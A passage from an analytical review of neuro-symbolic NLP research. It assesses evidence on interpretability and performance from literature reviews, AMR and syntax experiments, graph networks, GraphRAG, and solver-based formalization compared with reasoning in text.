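The review's most surprising finding was that many studies using linguistic structure, such as parse trees, met none of the five goals. The review says this "runs counter to the intuition that language is a natural fit" for neuro-symbolic methods, but does not explain it. Part of the reason may be that ordinary accuracy is not one of the goals. A paper that feeds parse trees to a classifier and reports better accuracy, without discussing reasoning or interpretability, would meet none of them. The finding is therefore weak evidence against linguistic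 structure, and only experiments that add and remove the structure can show whether it helps.

### Which designs came out ahead

Hamilton and colleagues sort the studies they reviewed into four designs based on Kautz's types: sequential (symbols as input), nested (a symbolic program calls networks), cooperative (a network and a symbolic reasoner work together) and compiled (logic in the network's structure or training). For each design they give a promise ratio, the share of possible goals that its studies met. Their results do not clearly support the conclusion in their abstract that compiled systems meet the most goals.

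| Design | Studies | Promise ratio as published | Goals met in the study-by-study results | Studies reporting interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 4 | 45% | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 |
| Cooperative | 9 | 40% | 18 of 45 (40%) | 4 |
| Compiled | 21 | 29.5% | 42 of 105 (40%) | 8 |
| Sequential | 25 | 21.6% | 27 of 125 (21.6%) | 6 |

Compiled systems rank third of four by the published ratios, with 29.5%. But that figure seems to be a mistake, because the detailed results give 40%, while the other three ratios match the detailed results exactly. The journal version, *Is neuro-symbolic AI meeting its promises in natural language processing?*, still has 29.5%.

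With the corrected figure, compiled systems are level with cooperative ones and behind nested ones. However, the ratio for nested systems comes from only four studies, so one goal more or less would change it by five percentage points. Compiled systems account for 42 of the 96 goals met, more than any other type, but mainly because there are more of them than of nested or cooperative systems. The only study that met all five goals describes a compiled system by Chaudhury and colleagues that learns readable rules for playing text-based games.

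Hamilton and colleagues make a similar slip in their conclusion. They say that the seven highest-scoring studies are all cooperative or compiled, and call this good news for the field, but their own classification lists one of the seven, NeuralLog, as nested.

Hamilton and colleagues also changed their main finding after their first submission, which covered 34 studies. In that version's abstract, they favored explicit reasoning and knowledge stored in relational structures. Two referees complained that it covered too few papers, and one could find none from the ACL conferences, the main venues for language research. With 59 studies, they favored compiled logic instead and reported no clear link between the type of knowledge representation and the goals met. Because the finding changed when they added 25 papers, it is not a safe guide to which design to build.

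The low score of sequential systems does hold up. They met about half the share of goals that the other designs did, and only 6 of 25 reported interpretability. This fits the theoretical point that a network given symbols as input need not rely on them for its answer. The score could also be low because half of these studies never mention reasoning, so they automatically miss one of the five goals.

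### Why the reviews cannot settle the performance claim

All 59 studies reported accuracy equal to or better than their benchmarks. That would be a remarkable record for any method, and selective publication is likely part of the explanation, which weakens the support for the performance claim. A new architecture that loses to its baseline is hard to publish, particularly with the highly ranked publishers that the review favored. If adding symbols made no difference on average, but researchers wrote up only the attempts that happened to beat the baseline, the published record could look much the same.

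Hamilton and colleagues do not compare accuracy across the studies because nearly every study used a different dataset and the measures of performance varied. If one system detected emotions in conversation with 90% accuracy and another solved math problems with 70% accuracy, readers could not tell from those figures which design was better. Other researchers could not easily rerun the systems on a common test either, because more than 80% of the studies did not provide source code or details of the computing environment.

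The review calls for shared benchmarks, which Hitzler, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) take as its main lesson in *Neuro-Symbolic AI and the Semantic Web*, the editorial for the journal's special issue. But at an IBM workshop in 2022, Gary Marcus pointed out that a model can become very good at one test without solving the underlying reasoning problem. The participants broadly agreed that a good benchmark needs many different kinds of task.

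Delvecchio and colleagues came closer to comparing systems directly. They collected 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024 in leading language processing and computer vision venues, and looked for cases where a neuro-symbolic system and a purely neural one had been evaluated on the same real-world test. They excluded many evaluations because researchers had used synthetic datasets and toy tasks designed to suit their own new methods. Reported results were inconsistent even on a standard test. On WN18RR, a benchmark for predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, different papers reported substantially different results for the same neural baselines, so a new system can look better or worse depending on which paper's baseline results its developers copy.

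The comparisons that remained were mixed:

- **Extracting relations from documents.** A system that learns logical rules clearly beat a purely neural competitor on one benchmark and roughly matched it on others.
- **Checking factual claims.** A system that builds proofs in a logic close to ordinary language was notably less accurate than its neural counterpart. Delvecchio and colleagues attribute this to its small training set.
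- **Spotting fake news from text and images.** The neuro-symbolic system was a few points behind, probably because its competitor used more advanced vision models.
- **Generating dialogue.** A system that shows the chain of facts behind each reply performed worse than neural methods.
- **Finding the structure of a conversation.** Logical constraints helped when labeled data were scarce, but a simpler neural model overtook the constrained one as the amount of labeled data grew.

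In another case, the neuro-symbolic system's win depends on the scoring method. LECTER, which reasons about how long events take, beat GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test about time in dialogues, but LECTER's score reflects whether its top two choices were right, while GPT-3.5's is ordinary accuracy.

These results are consistent with the claim that symbols can make up for missing data, but they don't support the broader claim that symbols improve performance in general. The conversation result is what one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. However, most of the paired systems differ in more than their use of symbols. The fake news systems had different vision models and the fact-checkers had different training methods, so neither performance gap can be attributed to symbols alone.

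### Reviewers who judged interpretability for themselves

Some reviews take the interpretability claim for granted. *Neuro-Symbolic Methods in Natural Language Processing* (Akter, Sultan and Cuzzocrea, 2025) describes the field in its abstract as combining neural learning with "the clear interpretability of symbolic methods". Delvecchio and colleagues excluded methods they considered non-interpretable, so their sample cannot show how common interpretability is. They do separate systems whose rules constrain the output from systems that reconstruct a line of reasoning afterwards, which is close to the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

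In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) examined 191 studies published since 2013, including work on vision and robotics-style control as well as language. They graded each study themselves instead of relying on authors' claims. The grades depended on whether a person can read the intermediate representation that connects the network to the logic, and whether a person can understand how the system reaches its decision. Each study was then placed in one of five categories, from low to high explainability.

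The lowest category has 74 studies, the next lowest has 110, and the top three have only seven in total. Zhang and Sheng conclude that the gains in explainability are "less evident than imagined".

One of their examples shows how strict their standard is. Lemos and colleagues built a system that predicts missing links in a knowledge graph. It turns each entity and relation into a list of numbers, updates these lists by passing messages along the graph's links, and uses another network to convert the result back into a named relation. The input and output are readable, but nothing in between is, so the low grade seems fair. Hamilton and colleagues also did not credit this system with interpretability.

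A system by Marconato and colleagues is harder to grade. A network recognizes concepts such as color and shape, and explicit rules then compute the answer from them. Zhang and Sheng put this system in the lowest category too, because the step from image to concept happens inside the network's weights. By that reasoning, hardly any system that learns its concepts could score well. People can read how this system's symbols lead to the answer, but not how the network chose those symbols. The grade combines these two kinds of interpretability, which are better assessed separately. A reader who cares mainly about how symbols lead to answers would find more interpretability in these 191 studies than Zhang and Sheng did.

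Zhang and Sheng's result is a useful correction to studies that count authors' claims of interpretability. In Hamilton and colleagues' sample, authors called about one system in three interpretable. Zhang and Sheng, as outsiders, applied their own criteria to a larger and broader sample and placed fewer than one system in twenty-five above the second-lowest grade. Because the samples differ, the two figures do not measure how much authors exaggerate. Zhang and Sheng also graded only the systems' designs and did not test whether the explanations were faithful or useful.

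### What researchers mean by reasoning, and whether they think structure is needed

One reason these reviews are hard to combine is that researchers use the word "reasoning" for different things. Among the 34 studies that reported reasoning, Hamilton and colleagues found researchers who modeled it on:

- two systems in the mind, one for quick association and one for structured inference
- analogies between concepts
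- logical rules about relations between entities
- fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true
- pairs of causes and effects
- step-by-step descriptions of how people reach a conclusion

Many justified their choice by saying that people think this way. Hamilton and colleagues find this inconsistent because the accounts of how people think differ, and because people often make reasoning errors, while logic is meant to guarantee valid conclusions. They argue that designers should choose a kind of reasoning that suits the task. Strict logic suits a math problem with one exact answer, but everyday language often requires background knowledge and revising conclusions when new evidence arrives. Two papers that both report "reasoning" may therefore be referring to very different processes.

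Researchers also disagree about whether language systems need explicit structure. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022. Respondents split almost evenly on whether linguistic structure is necessary for solving important problems in the field. When asked to predict their colleagues' answers, they underestimated support for linguistic structure and greatly overestimated how many believed that larger models and more data could solve practical problems.

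The survey took place several months before the release of ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed considerably since then. Respondents gave their views on what is needed to solve problems, so their answers are relevant to the performance claim rather than to interpretability.

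## Experiments that add linguistic structure or knowledge graphs to language models

Controlled experiments change only the symbolic input, so they avoid the main weakness of the comparisons that reviewers collected. That input may be a graph of the sentence or a graph of facts. A sentence graph comes from the sentence itself, so it only makes information the model already has more explicit, whereas a knowledge graph can contain facts that the question leaves out.

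### From a sentence to a graph in a prompt

Take the sentence "Ada wants to see Ben." Researchers write its AMR graph as text like this:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (p / person :name (n / name :op1 "Ada"))
   :ARG1 (s / see-01
      :ARG0 p
      :ARG1 (p2 / person :name (n2 / name :op1 "Ben"))))
```

The label want-01 stands for a numbered dictionary sense of "want". ARG0 marks who wants something, and ARG1 marks what they want. The letter p stands for Ada and appears twice because Ada would also do the seeing, which the English sentence only implies. AMR does not record tense, so "Ada wanted to see Ben" has the same graph.

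The experimenter pastes the parser's graph into the prompt below the sentence. In *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) told the model it could refer to the graph if that helped with the task. Their comparison prompt contained only the sentence.

### The dispute over AMR

Researchers reported gains in extracting information, answering questions and summarizing when they trained earlier systems on AMR. Many of these systems were built on smaller language models such as BERT and T5. Jin and colleagues compare AMR to Arabic numerals, which make "388 + 12" easier to work with than "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve". But the earlier systems were trained to use the graphs, while a large language model has already been trained mostly on ordinary text, so ordinary text may be the representation it uses best.

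Jin and colleagues' results with GPT-4 fit this explanation. The table shows the score on each task, the change when the prompt included AMR, and the share of examples on which the output got better or worse.

| Task | Text only | Change with AMR | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translating English to German | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
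| Detecting logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extracting biomedical events | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Adding AMR changed more than a third of GPT-4's outputs on the first two tasks. If people could tell in advance which examples would benefit, they could use AMR only on those. But the best classifier that Jin and colleagues trained to predict this reached an F1 score of only 34 out of 100, compared with 16 for random guessing.

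Idioms were one clear weakness of AMR. The graph of "Her swan song disappointed her fans" looks more like the graph of a sentence about a bird's song than one about a final performance. On two sets of paraphrases containing slang, AMR lowered scores by 6.6 and 8.8 points. Parser mistakes seem a less likely cause, because graphs checked by human annotators did no better than parser output on a name-finding test, though that test had only 131 sentences.

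Jin and colleagues also read GPT-4's reasoning on 50 paraphrase problems. The model listed the similarities and differences between two graphs with an F1 score of 97%, but its final answer agreed with that list only 80% of the time. This result also counts against the interpretability claim for this design, since a reader could have checked the graphs and the list and still have mispredicted the model's answer.

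In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that the models had failed to benefit because AMR's code-like format was unfamiliar. They tried two remedies. One was to rewrite the graph as short English sentences, such as "One person saw something". The other was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ten tasks together. Half of the training examples included a structure (AMR, a logical formula or a parse tree), and half had only text.

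The reported F1 score for detecting paraphrases rose from 68.9 with text-only training to 81.0 with structure. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it rose from 35.5 to 54.9.

Those SNLI scores should have looked suspiciously low. Guessing among three equally common labels scores about 33%, so the text-only model had learned almost nothing from its training. BERT, a much older and smaller model, scores about 91% from text alone, far above even the improved score of 54.9%.

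In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) repeated the experiment on nine of the ten tasks. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the method from its description. They chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, separately for the text-only and AMR versions, and ran each version with five random seeds. They also added a second model, Qwen3-8B. The table compares the two papers' results for Llama trained on all the tasks together. Zhang and colleagues' scores with structure average their three kinds of structure.

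| Task | 2025: text only | 2025: with structure | 2026: text only | 2026: with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Movie review sentiment | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Biomedical events | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

On the first four tasks, properly trained text-only models beat the earlier models with structure, and adding AMR then made little difference. On the biomedical task, both new scores were lower than the old ones, but AMR did not help there either.

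Nguyen and colleagues made 36 comparisons in all, covering nine tasks, two models, and training on all tasks together or on each separately. Only two differences were statistically significant, one in favor of AMR and one in favor of text. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two. (The published significance values do not all match the averages and spreads printed alongside them. Recalculating from those figures picks out different pairs, but again only a few, and in both directions.)

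They then tested the most obvious ways in which AMR might still have been at a disadvantage:

- **The model may not know how to read AMR.** They first trained it to turn graphs back into sentences, which it learned to do nearly as well as a specialized system. It still gained nothing on the tasks.
- **The tasks may be too easy.** They added four with longer inputs, including summarizing news and finding who did what in a passage. Llama scored only about 50 on finding event participants, so it had room to improve. Across 16 comparisons, AMR had the higher average in three, text in ten, and they tied in three.
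- **Pasted text may be a poor way to deliver a graph.** They trained a separate network to turn each graph into lists of numbers that the language model could take in directly. This brought no consistent improvement.
- **A larger model may make better use of it.** With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, AMR was ahead in nine of 18 comparisons, though each version had only one run.

The replication is much stronger evidence because its text-only models perform as expected. It does not cover every kind of linguistic structure, or structure supplied during a model's original training.

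### Whether the graph adds anything to the sentence

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an explanation for the null result, that the models already work out from plain text the relations that AMR spells out. Their test uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

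The researchers took 178 sentences, each with its graph, and had another language model describe the graph's relations in plain English. For the sentence about Ada, the description might read "Someone wants something. The person who wants it is Ada. Ada wants to see Ben." They then measured how well a model predicted the description after reading the sentence alone, and after reading the sentence and its graph. If the graph conveys relations that the model had missed, adding it should lower the model's perplexity, meaning that the model predicts the description better.

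With the full graph, perplexity fell from 4.42 to 3.64 for the original Llama. In a third condition, the model received only the graph's labels (want, see, person, "Ada", "Ben") without the links between them, and perplexity still fell to 3.72. About 90% of the improvement therefore came without any information about who does what to whom. For the original Qwen model, the labels alone worked slightly better than the full graph.

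The control is limited because the labels reveal many of the words in the description. The experiment therefore shows only that the links add very little once a model has the sentence and the labels. The full graph did slightly better than the labels in six of the eight model versions, but never by more than 0.10. The result still strongly supports the explanation, since the links are the part of AMR that was supposed to help.

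### Training models on grammar

*Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* (Glavaš and Vulić, 2021) reported a similar result several years earlier for syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence. The researchers supplied syntax through training instead of the prompt. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text, to find the grammatical links between words in sentences that linguists had annotated. Both models became excellent parsers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on language tasks and compared them with copies without the grammar training.

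BERT's accuracy rose from 84.1 to 84.4 on inference between sentences, but fell from 92.4 to 91.9 on paraphrases and from 60.7 to 58.8 on questions about social situations. Its one notable gain was from 53.3 to 56.7 on HANS, a set of inference problems in which two sentences share most of their words but differ in grammar. RoBERTa fell from 67.4 to 64.5 on the same problems, which suggests that it had already learned the useful grammar from its additional training text.

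Glavaš and Vulić found larger gains with multilingual BERT, which had been trained on much less text in some languages. After grammar training in Turkish, its accuracy on two-choice questions about cause and effect rose from 52.0%, barely above chance, to 57.4%. As a control, they trained another copy to predict hidden words in the same Turkish sentences, without the grammatical annotations, and it reached 56.4%. On Chinese paraphrases, grammar training raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, and training on plain text raised it to 78.6%. Most of the benefit came from training on more text in the language, except on the Chinese cause-and-effect questions, where the annotations accounted for about half of the gain.

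Syntactic information can still help with problems that depend on syntax. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) tested models on sentences with parses added to the input. In one kind of problem, the model had to decide whether "The tourists and senators admired the athletes" implies that the tourists admired the athletes. With parses, the larger version of BERT improved from 64.4% to 86.6% on these problems. But parses made results worse on problems that depended on the meanings of particular words. *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders* (2020) trained BERT to imitate a grammar-based model. According to Glavaš and Vulić, this helped with tasks such as parsing but slightly hurt general language understanding.

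### How a graph network joins a text network

Knowledge graphs should have a better chance of helping, because they can supply facts that the model lacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, studied a popular design for multiple-choice questions that handles each possible answer as follows:

1. A text encoder, such as RoBERTa, turns the question and the answer into a list of numbers, from which a small layer computes a text score.
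2. A search program finds the concepts mentioned in the question and answer and retrieves the links around them from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge.
3. A graph neural network gives each concept a list of numbers, updates the lists by passing messages along the links, and turns the result into a graph score.
4. The system adds the two scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

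Papers often describe the third step as reasoning over the graph. To find out what this step did, Wang and colleagues removed as much of these networks as they could without losing accuracy. They found that the networks didn't need the numbers that initially represented each concept's meaning. Accuracy depended on the type of each link, such as "is used for", and whether it connected concepts from the question or the answer.

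They then built a replacement that reduces every list to a single number. It learns a weight for each type of link and adds up the weights across the graph. As a simplified example, suppose the question is where people keep books, and the system has learned a weight of 0.8 for "is located at" and 0.3 for "is related to". If "shelf" has one link of the first type and two of the second, its graph score is 1.4, while "river", with a single "is related to" link, scores 0.3. The calculation does not use the fact that the question is about books.

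| System | Parameters in the graph part | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | None | 68.7% |
| With QA-GNN, the best earlier graph network | About 2.8 million | 73.4% |
| With Wang and colleagues' counter | About 3,000 | 74.5% |

An even cruder version, which fed raw counts of each link type into a small network, reached 74.1%. The counter also scored higher than QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with 70.3% against 67.8%.

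The graph improved accuracy by almost six points on CommonsenseQA, which supports the performance claim for a model of RoBERTa's size. The interpretability claim has less support, because a diagram of the path from "book" to "shelf" would be a poor explanation of an answer that a count of link types can reproduce. Wang and colleagues call their counter interpretable because people can print its numbers and trace the score. People can do this, but the trace would show a tally rather than a line of reasoning. The counter's matching accuracy does not prove that the larger networks were also counting, so the experiments in which Raman and colleagues corrupted the graphs themselves are a useful further test.

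### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

Most current systems add outside facts by retrieval. A search program finds passages relevant to the question, and the language model reads them before answering. In the graph version, a language model first extracts facts from the documents as triplets, such as (Ada, wrote, report), and the search program then follows links between the triplets.

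*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using, where the methods allowed, the same document chunks, search model, limit of ten retrieved items and Llama model for writing answers. Among the test sets, Natural Questions mostly needs one fact per answer, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require combining several.

| What the model reads | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
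|---|---|---|---|
| Passages found by text search | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triplets only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triplets and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| Passages and layered summaries, with no knowledge graph (RAPTOR) | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 |

Triplets did badly as a substitute for text, partly because extraction loses information. Only about 66% of the people, places and things that were correct answers appeared anywhere in the graphs. The graph was useful as an index for finding passages, which the model then read in ordinary language. Even then, it helped only when questions required several facts, and by about three points. RAPTOR, which uses no knowledge graph, gained roughly half as much over text search, so some of the benefit comes from organizing the documents rather than from symbols.

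The gains came mainly on certain kinds of questions. HippoRAG2 raised accuracy from 30.7% to 49.9% on MultiHop-RAG questions about the order of events. It lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 85.7% on questions that the documents could not answer, because the model more often answered when it should have declined.

Other comparisons also found that graph retrieval does not always help. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that plain text retrieval matched or beat graph retrieval on simple factual questions, where the additional graph material could be redundant or distracting. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) searched an existing knowledge graph without using the meaning of the text, and the top result was correct only 14% of the time. Adding a search by meaning improved this considerably. In preliminary tests of *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) on complex documents with text and images, graph methods did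 not consistently beat BM25, a decades-old formula for ranking documents by keywords.

Methods that retrieve the same number of items can differ greatly in the time and tokens they use. Han and colleagues took between 5,560 and 7,702 seconds to build a graph for MultiHop-RAG, depending on the method, and 135 seconds to prepare the text index. On a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG2 processed 17.4 million tokens in total and scored 0.525 overall, while text retrieval processed 4.9 million and scored 0.511. When Han and colleagues let the methods search repeatedly, text retrieval and the graph methods all generally improved, though the graph methods usually stayed ahead on MultiHop-RAG.

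The choice of model for building the graph also complicates the comparison. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama generating the answers, text retrieval scored 65.8% on MultiHop-RAG. A graph method scored 71.2% with a graph built by GPT-4o-mini and 75.1% with one built by the stronger GPT-4o. Better graphs help, but GPT-4o had processed every document in advance, and the text system had no such help. Some of the nine-point gain over text retrieval may therefore come from GPT-4o rather than the graph.

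Building a knowledge graph costs money up front but can shorten later prompts. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), the average prompt was 875 tokens long with graph retrieval and 2,814 with text retrieval. Extracting the graph cost about €72. At €1 per million input tokens, the shorter prompts would save that much after about 37,000 questions, not counting the nearly three hours needed to train the graph encoder.

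### When supplied structure helps

Adding structure helps most when the model is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment without fine-tuning, rewriting the structures as English sentences improved the small Llama model on all ten tasks, GPT-3.5 on eight, and GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three, on four. A larger model can also make up for a missing graph. On the official CommonsenseQA test, RoBERTa scored 72.1% alone and 76.2% with Wang and colleagues' counter, while UnifiedQA, a text-only model about 30 times larger, scored 79.1%. On OpenBookQA, however, the counter system scored higher than UnifiedQA.

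Adding linguistic structure also tends to help when training data is scarce. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) trained small networks to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and they did better after first learning detailed grammatical tags. Simple labels such as "noun" and "verb" gave much of the same benefit. *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) likewise reports that training on sentence structure helped models learn from few examples. This advantage should matter most for languages with little written text, although the Turkish experiment suggests checking first whether more plain sentences would work as well.

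Better models are steadily removing the first of these conditions, and they need fewer examples of each new task. They still need facts that were never in their training data, such as the contents of a company's private files. Developers can usually supply these facts as ordinary text, so a knowledge graph is worth building mainly when answers depend on connecting facts scattered across many documents.

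## Experiments that compare solvers with reasoning in text

A language model given a graph in its prompt still has to work out the answer, whereas a model that formalizes the problem leaves that to a solver or interpreter. Researchers test whether this improves accuracy by giving a model the same problems twice, once to solve in text and once to formalize. Solvers were more accurate in most of these comparisons in 2023 and 2024, but reasoning models working in text have since been more accurate in many.

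### How the experiments work

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* by Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) includes an example problem in which James and John need to meet for an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. James is busy from 11:30 to 12:00 and from 14:30 to 15:00. John has four meetings: one of 90 minutes starting at 9:30, one of 30 minutes at 11:30, one of an hour at 12:30 and one of two hours at 14:30. The only hour when both are free starts at 13:30.

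For direct solving, the prompt contains the problem and asks for a time. For formalization, the experiment follows the steps of Logic-LM, in which the model writes a program, a solver or interpreter runs it, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt. The prompt may include a finished program as an example or show only the format of the answer. Some experimenters also send the program back when the solver finds no solution, and Amonkar and colleagues allowed up to five rewrites. A checking program then compares the output with the known answer or tests it against every constraint in the problem.

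The choice of formal language determines who designs the search. In ordinary Python, the language model writes the search itself. Here, times are in minutes after midnight:

```python
busy = [(690, 720), (870, 900),                          # James
        (570, 660), (690, 720), (750, 810), (870, 990)]  # John

for start in range(540, 961, 30):
    if all(start + 60 <= b or start >= e for b, e in busy):
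        print(start)
```

With Z3, the model states what counts as a valid time and leaves the search to the solver:

```python
from z3 import *

start = Int("start")
s = Solver()
s.add(start >= 540, start + 60 <= 1020)
for b, e in busy:
    s.add(Or(start + 60 <= b, start >= e))
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

Both programs find 810, which is 13:30. Researchers count both as formalization, but the Python version can fail in another way. If the model had written the loop to try only whole hours, the program would have missed the answer even with every constraint right.

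He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, measured how much the error loop helps. They had GPT-4o write programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, without showing it an example. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 49% with one attempt to 71% with ten. On medium-sized logic puzzles, it stayed at 43% regardless of the number of attempts. The model evidently could not use error messages to fix its remaining mistakes on these puzzles.

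### Early gains

Optimism about solvers was common in 2023, when Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC appeared. Logic-LM, for example, reported an advantage of 18.4% over chain of thought. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, translated problems into first-order logic and ran a theorem prover. According to *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), its deductions were substantially more reliable than those made by reasoning in text.

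In program-aided prompting, the model writes Python and an interpreter does the arithmetic. An early version called PAL scored 72.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 61.2% on GSM-Hard, which replaces a number in each problem with a much larger one. GPT-4o, a far stronger model reasoning in text, fell from 94.6% to 69.1%. Its drop was more than twice as large as PAL's, presumably because an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones.

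The early tests tended to favor solvers. He and Wang point out that many used simple, artificial sentences that were easy to translate. Some also had unreliable answer keys. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of FOLIO, a popular set of logic problems that Olausson and colleagues used to test LINC. The auditors found errors in 42.5% of its formalizations, and correcting the labels shifted measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. A shift that large could hide or create a gain as large as those the early papers reported.

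Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, separated translation from calculation. A model first wrote a plan, which was a Python program for arithmetic problems or a set of formulas for logic problems. Then either the model worked through the plan in text or a solver (a Python interpreter or Z3) ran it. The model wrote the plan in both cases, so the difference in results shows what the solver adds after translation.

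The solver was more accurate than chain of thought in most settings, even though the researchers replaced unusable plans with random guesses on multiple-choice questions and marked them wrong on other questions. Most of the benefit of chain of thought came from carrying out the steps, which solvers do better, and little came from writing a plan and then answering immediately. Sprague and colleagues therefore called chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

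Solvers are not universal, because some problems cannot readily be stated formally. One test question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. A person thinks of a waterfall, but there is no agreed formal system in which to state the problem. However, chain of thought did not help much with such questions either. Across 110 published papers, it raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, while scores on everything else rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. In 2024, reasoning in text was therefore most useful on the problems that solvers could already handle better. But these experiments used models that wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to, and reasoning models are much harder for solvers to outperform.

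### Search size and unstated premises

He and Wang compared the two methods on several types of problem. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent. "One example" means the prompt included a finished program that translated a similar problem sentence by sentence.

| Task | Reasoning in text | Prolog, no example | Python, no example | Python, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a hidden input (GSM-Reversed) | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
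| Arithmetic with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 69.1 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Logic grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 28.2 | 28.9 | 38.1 | 71.7 |
| Conclusions from everyday and scientific facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 | Not tested | Not tested |

The size of the search explains much of the gain on ZebraLogic. Each puzzle describes a row of houses and asks for facts about each one, such as who lives there and what they drink. With H houses and F features, there are (H!)^F possible arrangements. (He and Wang give H! × F, which is far too small.) Two houses and two features give 4 arrangements, four of each give 331,776, and six of each give about 140 quadrillion. On puzzles of these sizes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 100%, 10% and 0% by reasoning in text, while GPT-4o with Python solved 100%, 75% and 12.5%. A program can reliably try a value, reach a contradiction and go back thousands of times.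 But larger puzzles also have more clues to mistranslate, and the solver system's accuracy fell steeply too.

EntailmentBank, by contrast, requires only a few steps but leaves unstated many premises that people would fill in without noticing. Suppose the facts say that plants absorb carbon dioxide, and the question is about ferns. A Prolog program cannot connect the two unless somebody adds that ferns are plants. A language model reasoning in text supplies that premise automatically. He and Wang also found that the model had trouble formalizing statements about what is possible or necessary and sentences with several nested clauses.

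The experiment probably overstates the difference between these two tasks, because the scores being compared come from different conditions. The solver system scored 71.7% on ZebraLogic using Python with an example, and 27.4% on EntailmentBank using Prolog without one. Using Prolog without an example, it scored 28.9% on ZebraLogic, almost the same as reasoning in text. An example might have raised the EntailmentBank score too, although copying a program's style would not supply missing facts. Search size and unstated premises are still a plausible explanation for the difference.

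GPT-4o, released in 2024, is also old and is not a reasoning model. In 2026, *HyperLogic* tested three leading reasoning models on 200 ZebraLogic puzzles. They solved between 98.5% and 100% by reasoning in text, so a solver could barely improve accuracy on that test.

### Scheduling problems and reasoning models

Amonkar and colleagues ran the comparison with four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5) and two non-reasoning models. They used 100 problems from each of four datasets: ZebraLogic, and one each on scheduling meetings in a calendar, planning trips, and arranging to meet friends around a city.

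Formalization did worse than direct solving in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, according to the abstract. The paper's breakdown gives 12 of 16 for reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, which adds up to 16. By either count, formalization did worse about two-thirds of the time, mostly with reasoning models. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, and with 100 problems per dataset, a lead of a few points could be chance.

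The setup helped formalization by allowing up to five rewrites of a program but none of a direct answer. It also held formalization back, because the example in the prompt showed only the format of the answer. In He and Wang's experiment, including a finished program as an example nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on logic puzzles. The result therefore applies to a reasoning model given a simple instruction to write code. A carefully designed solver system might do better.

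Trip planning was the task where formalization most consistently did worse than reasoning in text. In one problem, a traveler has seven days for three cities and wants four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which adds up to nine. The plan works only if each travel day counts toward both the city the traveler leaves and the city they reach, but this rule isn't in the problem. Unstated premises of this sort hurt the solver on EntailmentBank, and they may explain part of the gap on trip planning.

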